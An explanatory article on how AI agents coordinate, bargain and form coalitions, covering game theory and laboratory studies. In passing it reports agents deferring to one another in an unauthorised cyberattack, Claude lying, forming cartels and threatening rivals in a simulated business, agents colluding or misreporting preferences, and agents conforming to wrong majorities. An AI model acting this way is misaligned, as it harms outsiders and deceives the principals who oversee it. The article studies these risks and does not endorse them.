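# Coordination, negotiation and coalitions among AI agents, and organisations that mix people and AI

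## What it means for AI agents to coordinate, bargain and join an organisation

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, answer customers, keep calendars and buy things. When agents work in the same place, or for people who deal with each other, what one agent does changes what the others can achieve. The agents may then have to divide a task, share something scarce, strike a bargain or side with some agents against others, and they increasingly do this alongside human colleagues. Research on how well they do it draws on game theory, computer science and the study of organisations.

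### What an agent is and how several of them connect

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program or sending an email, and feeds the outcome back to the model as new text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe this loop as plan, act, observe, repeated until the task is finished. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Words like "plan" and "negotiate" are shorthand for behaviour. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean that the agent produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they claim nothing about understanding or intent.

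During a run, a model has only its context to go on: the instructions, the messages so far and the results of its actions. Each running agent has its own context, even if a company starts twenty agents from one model with identical instructions. Information in one agent's context reaches the others only through a channel, such as a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file, database or calendar that one agent writes to and another later reads. Once such a channel lets one agent affect another, the group is a multi-agent system, even if nobody planned it. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that firms rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, with coding tools as the main exception. But assistants working for different employees could already encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and code.

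Groups also differ in who directs them. A coordinator is one agent that receives every person's request and decides for all of them. A team lead directs other agents, each of which keeps its own task or principal. In a peer-to-peer team, the agents have equal standing and can message one another. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared ways of organising groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams, some got a list of roles, and some got a "CEO" agent that assigned work. The games were bad under all three arrangements, with little difference between them. This was a single task, and one the models were poorly suited to, so the result doesn't show how much leadership matters in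 general. Anthropic observes more broadly that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a defined request and reply, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals.

### Three agents and one computing budget

Suppose that Ruth, Tomas and Ines work in one department, each with an agent, and that the department has 100 hours a week on a shared computer cluster. Ruth's agent has a job that needs 60 hours, Tomas's agent has one that needs 50, and Ines's agent has one that needs 30, for a total of 140 hours. Researchers have also tested real agents with a shared budget, but this imaginary case is enough to distinguish four things that people mix up in everyday speech.

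Suppose the cluster crashes whenever two large jobs start in the same hour. All the agents gain from having a starting order, and any order will do, so the only difficulty is predicting which slot the others will take. This is a coordination problem, and a simple rule such as alphabetical order solves it.

The agents could cooperate by each trimming its job so that all three fit into 100 hours, but each job would lose some accuracy. Whatever the other two agents do, Ruth gets a better result if hers does not trim. If none of them trims, the queue overruns and all three people miss their deadlines. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates.

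Agents negotiate by exchanging offers to try to reach an agreement. Ruth's agent might give up Monday morning in return for the whole weekend. Negotiation can help with either of the problems above, or it can divide a fixed number of hours, where each hour Ruth gains is one Tomas loses. It also makes private information valuable, since Tomas's agent does not have to reveal that his real deadline is Thursday.

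A coalition is a subset of the group that agrees to act together and share what it gains. For example, Ruth's job and Tomas's job might each include 20 hours of preparing the same data. If their agents prepare it once, the two jobs need 90 hours instead of 110, and the pair can divide the 20 hours saved. Ines's agent, which is outside the deal, may try to break it up by offering one of the two something better. Game theory has formal tests for which divisions would survive such an offer.

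### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens among agents that have the same objective. If all three agents served the department as a whole, and two of them reacted to a clash at noon by moving their jobs to two o'clock, they would clash again. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves do not share an objective, because they rank the outcomes differently. Hammond and colleagues tested a case of miscoordination with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works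 well when everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The exact failure rates matter little, because the test was small and the model weak, but conflicting conventions can cause the same failure between skilled agents.

In this classification, conflict means any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, in which at least one agent could have been better off without leaving another worse off. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. The agents don't have to be hostile to each other. If each of the three agents reserves all 100 hours just in case, and most of the hours go unused, that is conflict. Something similar happened when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents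 set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, because agents built on the same model tend to choose the same action at the same time.

Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group or breaks the rules that bind the agents. Ruth's and Tomas's agents would be colluding if they prepared the data once, went on claiming 110 hours, and kept the unused hours from Ines. The honest coalition makes the same pact and saves the same hours, but it does so openly and without leaving Ines worse off. Agents can collude without intending to, and even without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues give an example that predates language-model agents. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting software widely in 2017, and in local markets with two sellers,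 adoption raised margins by 28 per cent.

The three failures need separate names partly because a remedy for one can worsen another, as Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. Training agents to take orders from a lead agent should reduce miscoordination, but OpenAI believes that such training helped make its agents defer to one another in a cyberattack that nobody had authorised. Training agents to resist exploitation carries the opposite risk. After Anthropic introduced it, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending business. The behaviour disappeared once Anthropic dropped both that training and some business-specific training, so the case does not show which of them caused it. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that an agent with a good record on one kind of failure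 will do well on the others.

### From tool to member

An AI agent is a member of a group when it has a role, access to the group's systems, some freedom to start tasks unasked, and several colleagues who deal with it. A chatbot asked to draft a memo is a tool, because one person makes the request and decides what to do with the reply, and colleagues see only that person's work. Suppose the department puts an agent in charge of the cluster queue. It is in the team's chat channel, takes requests from Ruth, Tomas and Ines, can cancel a job, and posts a warning when the budget runs low. The agent is now a coordinator, and the department has become a small hybrid organisation, meaning one whose members include both people and AI agents.

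The agent creates problems that the memo-writing chatbot did not. Ruth and Ines may give it opposite instructions. Ruth may tell it something that Tomas should not hear. After a month without errors, Ines may stop checking its arithmetic. Some of these problems are familiar to managers, and Reid and colleagues expect existing controls, such as audit trails and the separation of duties, to apply to agents too. But dismissal and personal liability do not deter an agent, so Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be accountable for each one.

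Whether an agent is a tool or a member of an organisation is a matter of degree, and small product decisions affect it. For example, OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can text only their owners, and nobody else can text them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). But owners can also invite a dot to collaborate in Space, OpenAI's area for shared pages. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that dots will soon have email addresses, so that people can copy them on emails.

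All this became a practical matter for ordinary users and offices in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, describes it as reading its user's email, booking travel, negotiating and paying by card. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts after a month and a half, though this doesn't show how many had used Muse to negotiate. OpenAI's dots followed on 29 September. They work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, which many workplaces use for chat (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*). By 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they were on by default in the company's product for large organisations.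 Meta keeps each user's Muse on a separate virtual machine so that the agents cannot reach each other directly, but they can still communicate by email, for example when two users haggle over a second-hand car through their agents.

### Earlier history

Researchers studied how programs cooperate and compete long before language models existed. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which a player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but both score less if both defect than if both cooperate. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won that tournament and a larger second one. Meanwhile, computer scientists built systems in which one program announced a task and others bid for it, and the coordination of separate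 programs became its own field. Hammond and colleagues observe that until recently most of that field dealt with pure teamwork or pure competition, while nearly all real dealings mix the two. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances in private talks, also mixes them. In 2022 Meta's researchers presented Cicero, which joined a language model to a separate planning program. Over 40 online games against people, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Cicero could play only Diplomacy, whereas the agents of 2026 are general-purpose models that weren't built for a particular game.

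### What can count as evidence

A team of agents may do better than one agent merely because it uses more computing. For example, ten agents may find more errors in a program than one agent does because they have had ten times as many tries. Crediting the teamwork requires a single-agent baseline, which is the result one agent gets on the same task, ideally with the same computing budget. The results of several agents that don't communicate can also serve as a baseline.

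Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software shows how much this matters. A team of agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the team used 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text used to measure a model's work) and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the team's advantage falls from nearly thirteenfold to about threefold per token. The team could also look anywhere, whereas the independent agents were told to stay within each project's core code, and roughly half of the team's finds were outside it. Counting only the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Teamwork may still have added something, since only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

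A baseline can also show why a group does badly. In another test, Anthropic divided the facts of a decision among four agents so that the facts they all held favoured the wrong option. Groups running Mythos 5, the best model in the comparison, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent holding all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could evidently weigh the evidence but failed to communicate it to each other. This comparison may be unrealistic when agents serve different people, because Ruth and Tomas, for example, might never let one agent see both their files. It would then be fairer to compare their agents with a coordinator that has limited access, or with Ruth and Tomas talking it over themselves.

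Researchers study these questions in several ways. With theory, they can work out what agents with stated goals would do if they reasoned well, and prove that an agreement is possible or would fall apart, but they can't determine what a particular model will do. Laboratory games put real models into situations with known payoffs, which helps isolate causes but gives poor evidence of whether the results would hold in ordinary work. Simulated governance bodies, in which agents write rules and vote on them over many rounds, can reveal slow developments that a short game would miss, though a single long run shows only one way events could unfold. Workplace-style tests add realistic files, tools and chat, but this makes success harder to define.

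Case reports come from outside the laboratory. One well-documented incident proves that something can happen but is almost no evidence of how often it does, especially when the company involved chooses what to publish. Experiments with mixed groups can randomly assign people to work with or without an AI member. This is the cleanest way to measure the effect on the people, but the groups tend to be strangers who meet briefly. Field studies follow real organisations for longer. Their usual weakness is that early adopters of agents differ from other firms and employees, unless the researchers can assign the agents at random. Whatever the method, a result applies only to the models tested. In Anthropic's four-agent test, the results of 36 and 85 per cent came from models made by the same company.

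## What game theory predicts about agreements and coalitions

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

### Trust in the stag hunt

*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) uses a story from Rousseau to study how cooperation starts. In this version, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing what the other will do. If both go after the stag, they catch it and each gets 4, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after a hare needs no help and gets 3.

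The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. The obstacle to hunting stag is doubt about what the other hunter will do. The game is not a social dilemma, because nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting stag. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is better only if p is above 75 per cent. A hunter who thinks p is 50 per cent should hunt hare, although both would do better if they both hunted stag.

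Larger groups need more trust. Skyrms quotes Hume's example, in which two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. If a hunter needs four others to turn up, the chance that all four do so has to reach 75 per cent, which requires each to be about 93 per cent reliable. With a thousand hunters, each must be 99.97 per cent reliable. These figures assume that the hunters decide independently. Agents running the same model often act alike, as they did in Anthropic's overloaded job queue. If four copies were certain to make the same choice, each would need to be only 75 per cent reliable.

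Repetition can turn a social dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. After every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, so the game lasts two and a half rounds on average. Each player either always defects or follows "Trigger", cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Two Trigger players expect 7.5 each, and one who switched to constant defection would expect only 7. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, and one who switched to Trigger would expect only 4. Both pairs are therefore equilibria, as in a stag hunt. A player no longer gains by defecting against a Trigger player, but still needs some trust to cooperate, because Trigger is the better choice only if the chance of meeting another Trigger player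 is more than two-thirds.

Players are also more likely to hunt stag if they can choose their partners. Skyrms finds that a population with random pairing and occasional mistakes spends nearly all its time hunting hare. In a model he built with Robin Pemantle, players return more often to partners they did well with, and the stag hunters end up hunting with each other. If players also occasionally copy whoever is most successful, the hare hunters gradually switch to hunting stag, as long as partnerships change faster than strategies.

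### Two agents and a price

A seller has an item that costs 60 to supply, and a buyer values it at 100. Any price in between benefits both, and the total gain is 40. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) looked for the price that two highly rational bargainers would expect if they were equally skilled and each fully knew the other's preferences.

Nash set conditions that a reasonable deal should meet, rather than modelling the haggling. No other available deal should be better for both sides. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they should gain equally. The chosen deal should stay the same if deals they would not have chosen are ruled out, or if either side's satisfaction is measured on a different scale. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, each measured from what that side gets if there is no deal.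 The product is largest at a price of 80, which is therefore the Nash bargaining solution. The gains there are 20 and 20, with a product of 400, while at 75 they are 15 and 25, with a product of 375.

Suppose a second buyer offers the seller 70. If the talks might collapse for reasons outside both sides' control, and the seller would then sell for 70, the seller's no-deal gain is 10. That leaves 30 to share, so the price rises to 85. But if the seller can only threaten to leave and take the 70, the buyer can ignore the threat, because the seller does better by staying and getting 80. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the general rule that an option to leave has no effect unless it beats what the bargaining would bring. A rival offer of 90 would beat the 80, so the first buyer would have to match it. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore,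 Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that this rule predicted outcomes well compared with the usual practice of treating every outside offer as the no-deal payoff.

Models of the haggling itself also support Nash's answer. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses bargainers who take turns making offers, under pressure from either impatience or the risk that talks will break down. As that pressure becomes very small, the only equilibrium approaches Nash's solution, with the no-deal point chosen to fit the kind of pressure. If one bargainer is more patient, that bargainer gets a larger share. For example, if waiting erodes the buyer's gains three times as fast as the seller's, the seller gets three-quarters of the 40 and the price is 90. Tomas's agent, in the cluster example, therefore has reason to hide his Thursday deadline. But two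 rational bargainers who don't know each other's limits can miss a deal that would have benefited both.

Even the alternating-offers model no longer predicts a single outcome when there is a third bargainer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game, due to Avner Shaked, in which three players take turns proposing a division that both of the others must accept. Every possible division is an equilibrium outcome unless a one-round delay destroys more than half the value.

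### What a coalition can secure

Another approach leaves out the sequence of offers and starts from the value of each possible coalition, which is the total its members can secure by acting together. The core is the set of divisions of the full group's value that give every coalition at least its own value, so that none can do better by leaving. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) treats the core as a prediction of what happens when players can freely regroup.

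In a game with three agents, A, B and C, any two can secure 100, and so can all three, but one alone gets nothing. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50 and keep 50, which leaves B with nothing and a reason to make the next offer. Every division can be outbid in this way, because a stable one would have to give each pair a combined share of at least 100. Adding up the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, and only 100 is available. The core, which is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by making its own deal, is therefore empty.

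Now suppose that all three together earn 150, while any pair can still secure 100. A and B need at least 100 between them, which leaves C at most 50, and the same limit applies to A and B individually. The shares can add up to 150 only if each is exactly 50, so the equal split is the only stable deal. No split would be stable if the total were 149, while many would be if it were 180, including 80, 50 and 50.

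The Shapley value is a standard of fair division that gives each agent the average amount it adds to the total when agents arrive in random order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In the game with 100 to share, the first arrival adds nothing, the second adds 100 and the third adds nothing. Each agent comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third. Serrano lists four conditions, and only this rule satisfies all four. The shares use up the whole total, agents that contribute equally receive equally, agents that contribute nothing receive nothing, and an agent's share in two games combined equals the sum of its shares in each. A division that is fair in this sense may still be unstable, because two agents with 33 each can leave and take 50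 each.

A stable deal can also be unfair. In the cluster example, suppose Ines's job needs the same 20 hours of data preparation as Ruth's and Tomas's. Any two agents that share the work save 20 hours, and all three together save 40. The equal split, a little over 13 hours each, is in the core. A deal that gives Ruth and Tomas 20 hours each and Ines none is also in the core, because neither Ruth nor Tomas could gain by leaving to work with Ines.

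The Shapley value can also measure voting power. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5 and three have 1 each. The three largest parties each get a third of the power, because any two of them form a majority, and the parties with one seat get none. If agents cast votes of different weights, the weights alone may be a poor guide to an agent's influence.

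### Choosing which group to join

Sometimes agents can't pay each other and can only choose whom to work with. In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the groups it could belong to based only on who is in them. In *Hedonic games*, Aziz and Savani (2016) count software agents among the possible players.

An outcome is a partition, which places every agent in exactly one group. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather work alone or move by itself to another group, even if it didn't need that group's consent. Individual stability is easier to satisfy, because the members of a group can refuse a newcomer who would make any of them worse off. Neither condition rules out gains from agents moving together. Suppose A works with B, and C works with D. A and C would rather work with each other, but all four agents prefer a pair to working alone or in a group of three. No agent gains by moving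 by itself, so the partition is Nash-stable, yet A and C would gain by leaving together to form a pair.

Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable partition. But *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) proves that one always exists if each agent values a group by adding up the values it assigns to the members, and any two agents assign each other the same value (restated in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, 2026). Whenever an agent moves to a group it prefers, the total value over all pairs in the same group rises. That total can't rise forever, so the moves eventually stop at a Nash-stable partition.

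Finding a stable partition is hard in general. According to *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012), Coralio Ballester proved that detecting a Nash-stable partition is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Letting agents move between groups one at a time does not avoid the problem. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) proves that, for several classes of games, it is hard even to determine whether such moves will end. In one class, agents that start alone may need exponentially many moves, even if both the group an agent leaves and the group it joins can veto the move.

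### A coalition game for language-model agents

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, adapted hedonic games to language models and called the result the LLM Coalition Formation Game. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for each of several skills, such as mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The value of a group S with k members is the average of its best scores in each skill, minus a coordination penalty: v(S) = average of best scores − 0.15 × k^1.3. The members share this value equally.

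Guo and colleagues illustrate the formula with three specialists. Two of them together are worth 0.21, or 0.10 each, and adding the third cuts the value to 0.07, or 0.02 each. They present this as a trade-off between wider skills and higher coordination overhead. But the formula gives the same three agents 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34 if they work alone, so none of them has a reason to join another. The same is true in the paper's experiment. Based on their published scores, each of the six agents would get at least 0.51 alone, whereas even a pair with perfect scores would get only 0.32 per member. The formula therefore predicts that agents maximising their share would work alone, not in the groups of about two that the paper reports.

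The model allows for mistakes through a margin of error, epsilon. An agent with epsilon-rational preferences reliably chooses the group that offers it more when the difference exceeds epsilon, but may choose either group when the difference is smaller. Guo and colleagues estimate epsilon at 0.14 to 0.22 for three models from 2024.

They then prove that, under certain conditions, a Nash-stable partition exists and agents can reach it in a manageable number of moves. Replacing a member with one who is at least as good at everything must never lower a group's value. Any two different shares open to an agent must differ by at least some minimum gap, and epsilon must be less than half of that gap. Every move that benefits the agent making it must also raise the combined value of all the groups. Because that combined value has a maximum, the moves must eventually stop, at a partition where no agent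 wants to move.

The last condition matters most, and it rules out free-riding. In another example from the paper, a strong agent with a single skill score of 1 earns 0.85 alone, and a weak one with a score of 0.4 earns 0.25. If they work together, each earns 0.32. The weak agent therefore gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving, so the pair never settles. The weak agent's move also cuts their combined value from 1.10 to 0.63. Under individual stability, the strong agent could refuse the newcomer, and both would stay alone.

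The condition on errors fails for the models that Guo and colleagues tested. They put the minimum gap at about 0.08, so epsilon would have to be below 0.04, far less than any of their estimates of it. The gap may be even smaller, because by their formula and published scores, one GPT-4 agent's share changes by only about 0.003 if it pairs with a particular Claude agent instead of the other GPT-4 agent.

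A second theorem therefore gives a probability instead of a guarantee. It depends mainly on consistency, which is how often an agent gives the same answer when asked again to compare the same two groups. With five close decisions at 86 per cent consistency and ten easy ones at 98 per cent, Guo and colleagues calculate at least a 35 per cent chance of stability, and they observed 73 per cent in their experiment. However, the calculation includes a factor of 0.90 that they estimated from the same experiment. With the theoretical minimum of 0.38, the bound falls to about 14 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. An agent that consistently prefers a worse group counts towards stability as much as one that judges correctly.

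Guo and colleagues show that checking whether a proposed partition is stable is easy, taking about 30 questions for six agents. Finding a stable partition is also manageable under the conditions of their first theorem. They argue that without those conditions the problem becomes as hard as Ballester's when the number of skills is unlimited. They don't supply the construction that would prove this, and it is needed because a special case of a hard problem can be easy.

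Real agents may break other assumptions of the model. It places each agent in one group at a time, but a company's agent may work on several projects. It assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might misreport to influence where others end up. It also assumes that an agent's payoff depends only on its own group, which leaves out cartels and other pacts that harm outsiders. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) restates the game and makes explicit that stability here covers moves by one agent, not joint departures, although agents would normally form a rival coalition by leaving together.

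Guarantees in related work are similarly fragile. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) starts from an earlier model in which agents gather around compromise texts. That model was guaranteed to settle because agents moved only to a group that was at least as large as their own and whose text they preferred to the status quo. The paper also considers more realistic agents, which can join smaller groups or act partly at random, but for these it relies on simulations instead of a proof.

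### Promises with and without enforcement

The core and the Shapley value assume that a coalition can carry out what its members agree. Serrano contrasts this with the branch of game theory in which players can make only self-enforcing agreements, which each player would keep out of self-interest. Most promises between AI agents today are messages, which can't enforce an agreement by themselves.

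Even so, messages help in the stag hunt. An agent that promises to hunt stag will want to keep its word if it expects the other to do the same, and with the payoffs above it gains nothing by lying. But if a hare is worth slightly more when the other hunter is chasing the stag, an agent that has decided to hunt hare gains by promising stag, so its promise is poor evidence of what it will do. In a one-off social dilemma, a promise to cooperate changes nothing, because defecting still gives a higher payoff.

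The agreement to trade at 80 is just as vulnerable to cheating. If the buyer pays first, a seller who keeps both the money and the item gains 80 instead of 20. A buyer who expects this won't pay, and the two lose the gain of 40 from trading. In the three-agent game worth 150, whichever agent receives the money can keep it all, so the promise of 50 each may not persuade the others to join.

Lack of enforcement also weakens the rival offers that make a deal unstable. When C offers B 60 to abandon A, that offer is only a promise too, and B may sensibly prefer a partner who has paid before. But enforcement can also stop the cycle of outbidding. If A and B sign a binding deal for 50 each, C can no longer win B over with a better offer, so the outcome depends on who signs first.

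Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein define a commitment as an action that limits a player's later choices in a way the player cannot undo. They share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often anyone can do this. An AI agent that writes "I will deliver on Friday" has not made such a commitment, because its principal can change its instructions, shut it down or replace the model, and the promise may drop out of its context before Friday.

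Something outside the agent has to enforce its promises. An escrow service can keep the buyer's money until the item arrives, and a program can make two transfers happen together or not at all. A cluster's scheduler can refuse any booking by Ruth's agent above the hours the agent agreed to. A contract can bind the principal, if the agent had authority to sign and the other side can find the principal and enforce the penalty. Reputation is a weaker substitute. As in the repeated game, it works only if the parties are likely to meet again and can recognise each other. A principal who can start another agent under a new name can escape a bad record.

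Binding commitments can also block agreements. If the seller's agent cannot accept less than 95, and the buyer knows it, the buyer's best response is to pay 95 and keep a gain of 5. The buyer's principal has the same incentive to fix a ceiling of 65. If each side sets its limit before learning the other's, there is no sale, even though any price between 60 and 100 would have benefited both.

### From possible agreements to actual behaviour

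Game theory is most reliable when it shows that an outcome is impossible. If any two of three agents can take the whole 100, and agents can leave a deal for a better one, then some pair can always outbid any division. Telling the agents to bargain more fairly won't change that. A designer would have to change the game, for example by making deals binding or by finding a task on which all three together earn at least 150 while any two still earn 100.

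Game theory predicts less when a game has more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the payoffs alone do not determine whether the players hunt stag or hare. Skyrms notes that people in experiments hunt stag even when it is risky. A language model might do the same, but it might also overlook a profitable counter-offer, or choose differently when the same payoffs come with a different story. We have to watch a model play to find out whether it is reliable enough to meet the 75 per cent threshold that theory gives.

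## Coordination and cooperation in laboratory games

If two slots on a computer cluster are equally good, an agent has no payoff-based reason to choose one over the other and can only go by what the other agents are doing. This is one of the simplest coordination problems, and researchers have tested groups of up to 1,000 agents on it.

### Agreement without a leader

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave agents a choice between two meaningless letters. Options with meaning would have skewed the choices, since the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". Half of the agents started with one letter and half with the other. At each step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it all the others' current choices and asked it to choose a letter. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no instruction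 to agree and nothing to gain by agreeing.

The ten models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, after about ten choices each, while agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

One formula fits the choices of every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. The probability that an agent chooses the first letter is

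P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first letter's lead, the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either letter. Suppose the first letter leads by 60 per cent to 40, so m is 0.2. With a β of 0.5, the next agent chooses it 55 per cent of the time, and the lead tends to shrink. With a β of 3, the agent chooses it 77 per cent of the time, and the lead tends to grow. The turning point is a β of 1. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

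A growing lead doesn't guarantee unanimity, because agents occasionally depart from the majority. With a β of 2, about 2 per cent of the agents disagree with the majority at any moment. In a group of 50 that is one agent, so the group soon agrees completely, if only for a moment. In a group of 1,000 it is about 20 agents, and they will almost never all rejoin the majority at once. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that the β needed for full agreement is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

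For most models, β also falls as the group grows. The critical group size is the size at which β drops below the level needed for full agreement. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above that level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested, so its critical size is unknown. Across models, the critical size rose roughly exponentially with the score on a general knowledge test. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, since the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run.

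The "human scale" in the title is Dunbar's number, a debated estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with about 150 to 200 others. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, cautions that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, whereas these agents saw only a list of choices. The comparison means little because maintaining 200 friendships is so different from copying the more common letter on a list. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), researchers at City St George's, University of London, studied how agents settle on shared names and found that the critical group size, at which behaviour changes, depends on both the model and what the agents are deciding.

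Following the majority is harmless when both options are equally good, but AI agents also do it when the majority is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two follow-up studies by overlapping teams. In one, models judged which of two lines matched a third. They were always right when asked alone, but began to give the wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it, especially a group of "scientists" or "judges". In the other, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), groups of 50 agents often settled on a position against the models' own leanings because early choices happened to give it a majority. A few agents that never changed their position could also convert the rest, which kept the new position even after those few had left.

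### When agents have to differ

In some tasks, agents do worse if they all act the same way. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game in which each agent names a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents each say 25, for a total of 250. If they all respond to "too low" by adding 10, the total jumps to 350, and if they all then subtract 10, it returns to 250. They would reach 300 in five rounds if one agent kept adding 10 to its number while the other nine kept theirs the same. Groups of people can usually solve this game by gradually taking on different roles like these.

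Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the first condition, agents received only the rules. The second added a persona for each agent, with a name, occupation, personality traits and values. The third also added an instruction to think about what other agents might do and how their own actions might affect the group.

Riedl measured how much information the agents' guesses provided about what would happen next, to tell a coordinated group from a collection of separate agents. He distinguishes two kinds of information. Synergy is information that the guesses provide only in combination, as when two agents' guesses predict the next total together but neither does alone. Redundancy is information that each guess provides by itself and the others repeat, which suggests that the agents are responding to the same goal. He then compared the results with shuffled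 data, in which he had broken the links between the agents, to check that the patterns were not coincidence.

All three conditions showed some synergy. Personas gave agents more stable habits, such as consistently guessing higher than others, but the guesses of any three agents still gave almost no information about the group's next error. They became informative only when agents were told to think about others, which also made the agents' roles more distinct. By these measures, the instruction turned a set of different agents into a group whose members adjusted to a common goal.

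However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes this result as showing that performance improves only when both are present. The result is a correlation across groups, and Riedl's test of whether the instruction raised success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many groups. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce. Riedl also did not compare the groups with a single agent, so the study doesn't show that working in a group helped.

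### Help that costs nothing

An agent that can coordinate may still not help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten agents, all running the same model, hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Over 20 rounds, agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks, and a sender keeps a copy of anything it sends. Every agent is told to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The obvious best policy is to ask for every piece you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is finished. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks.

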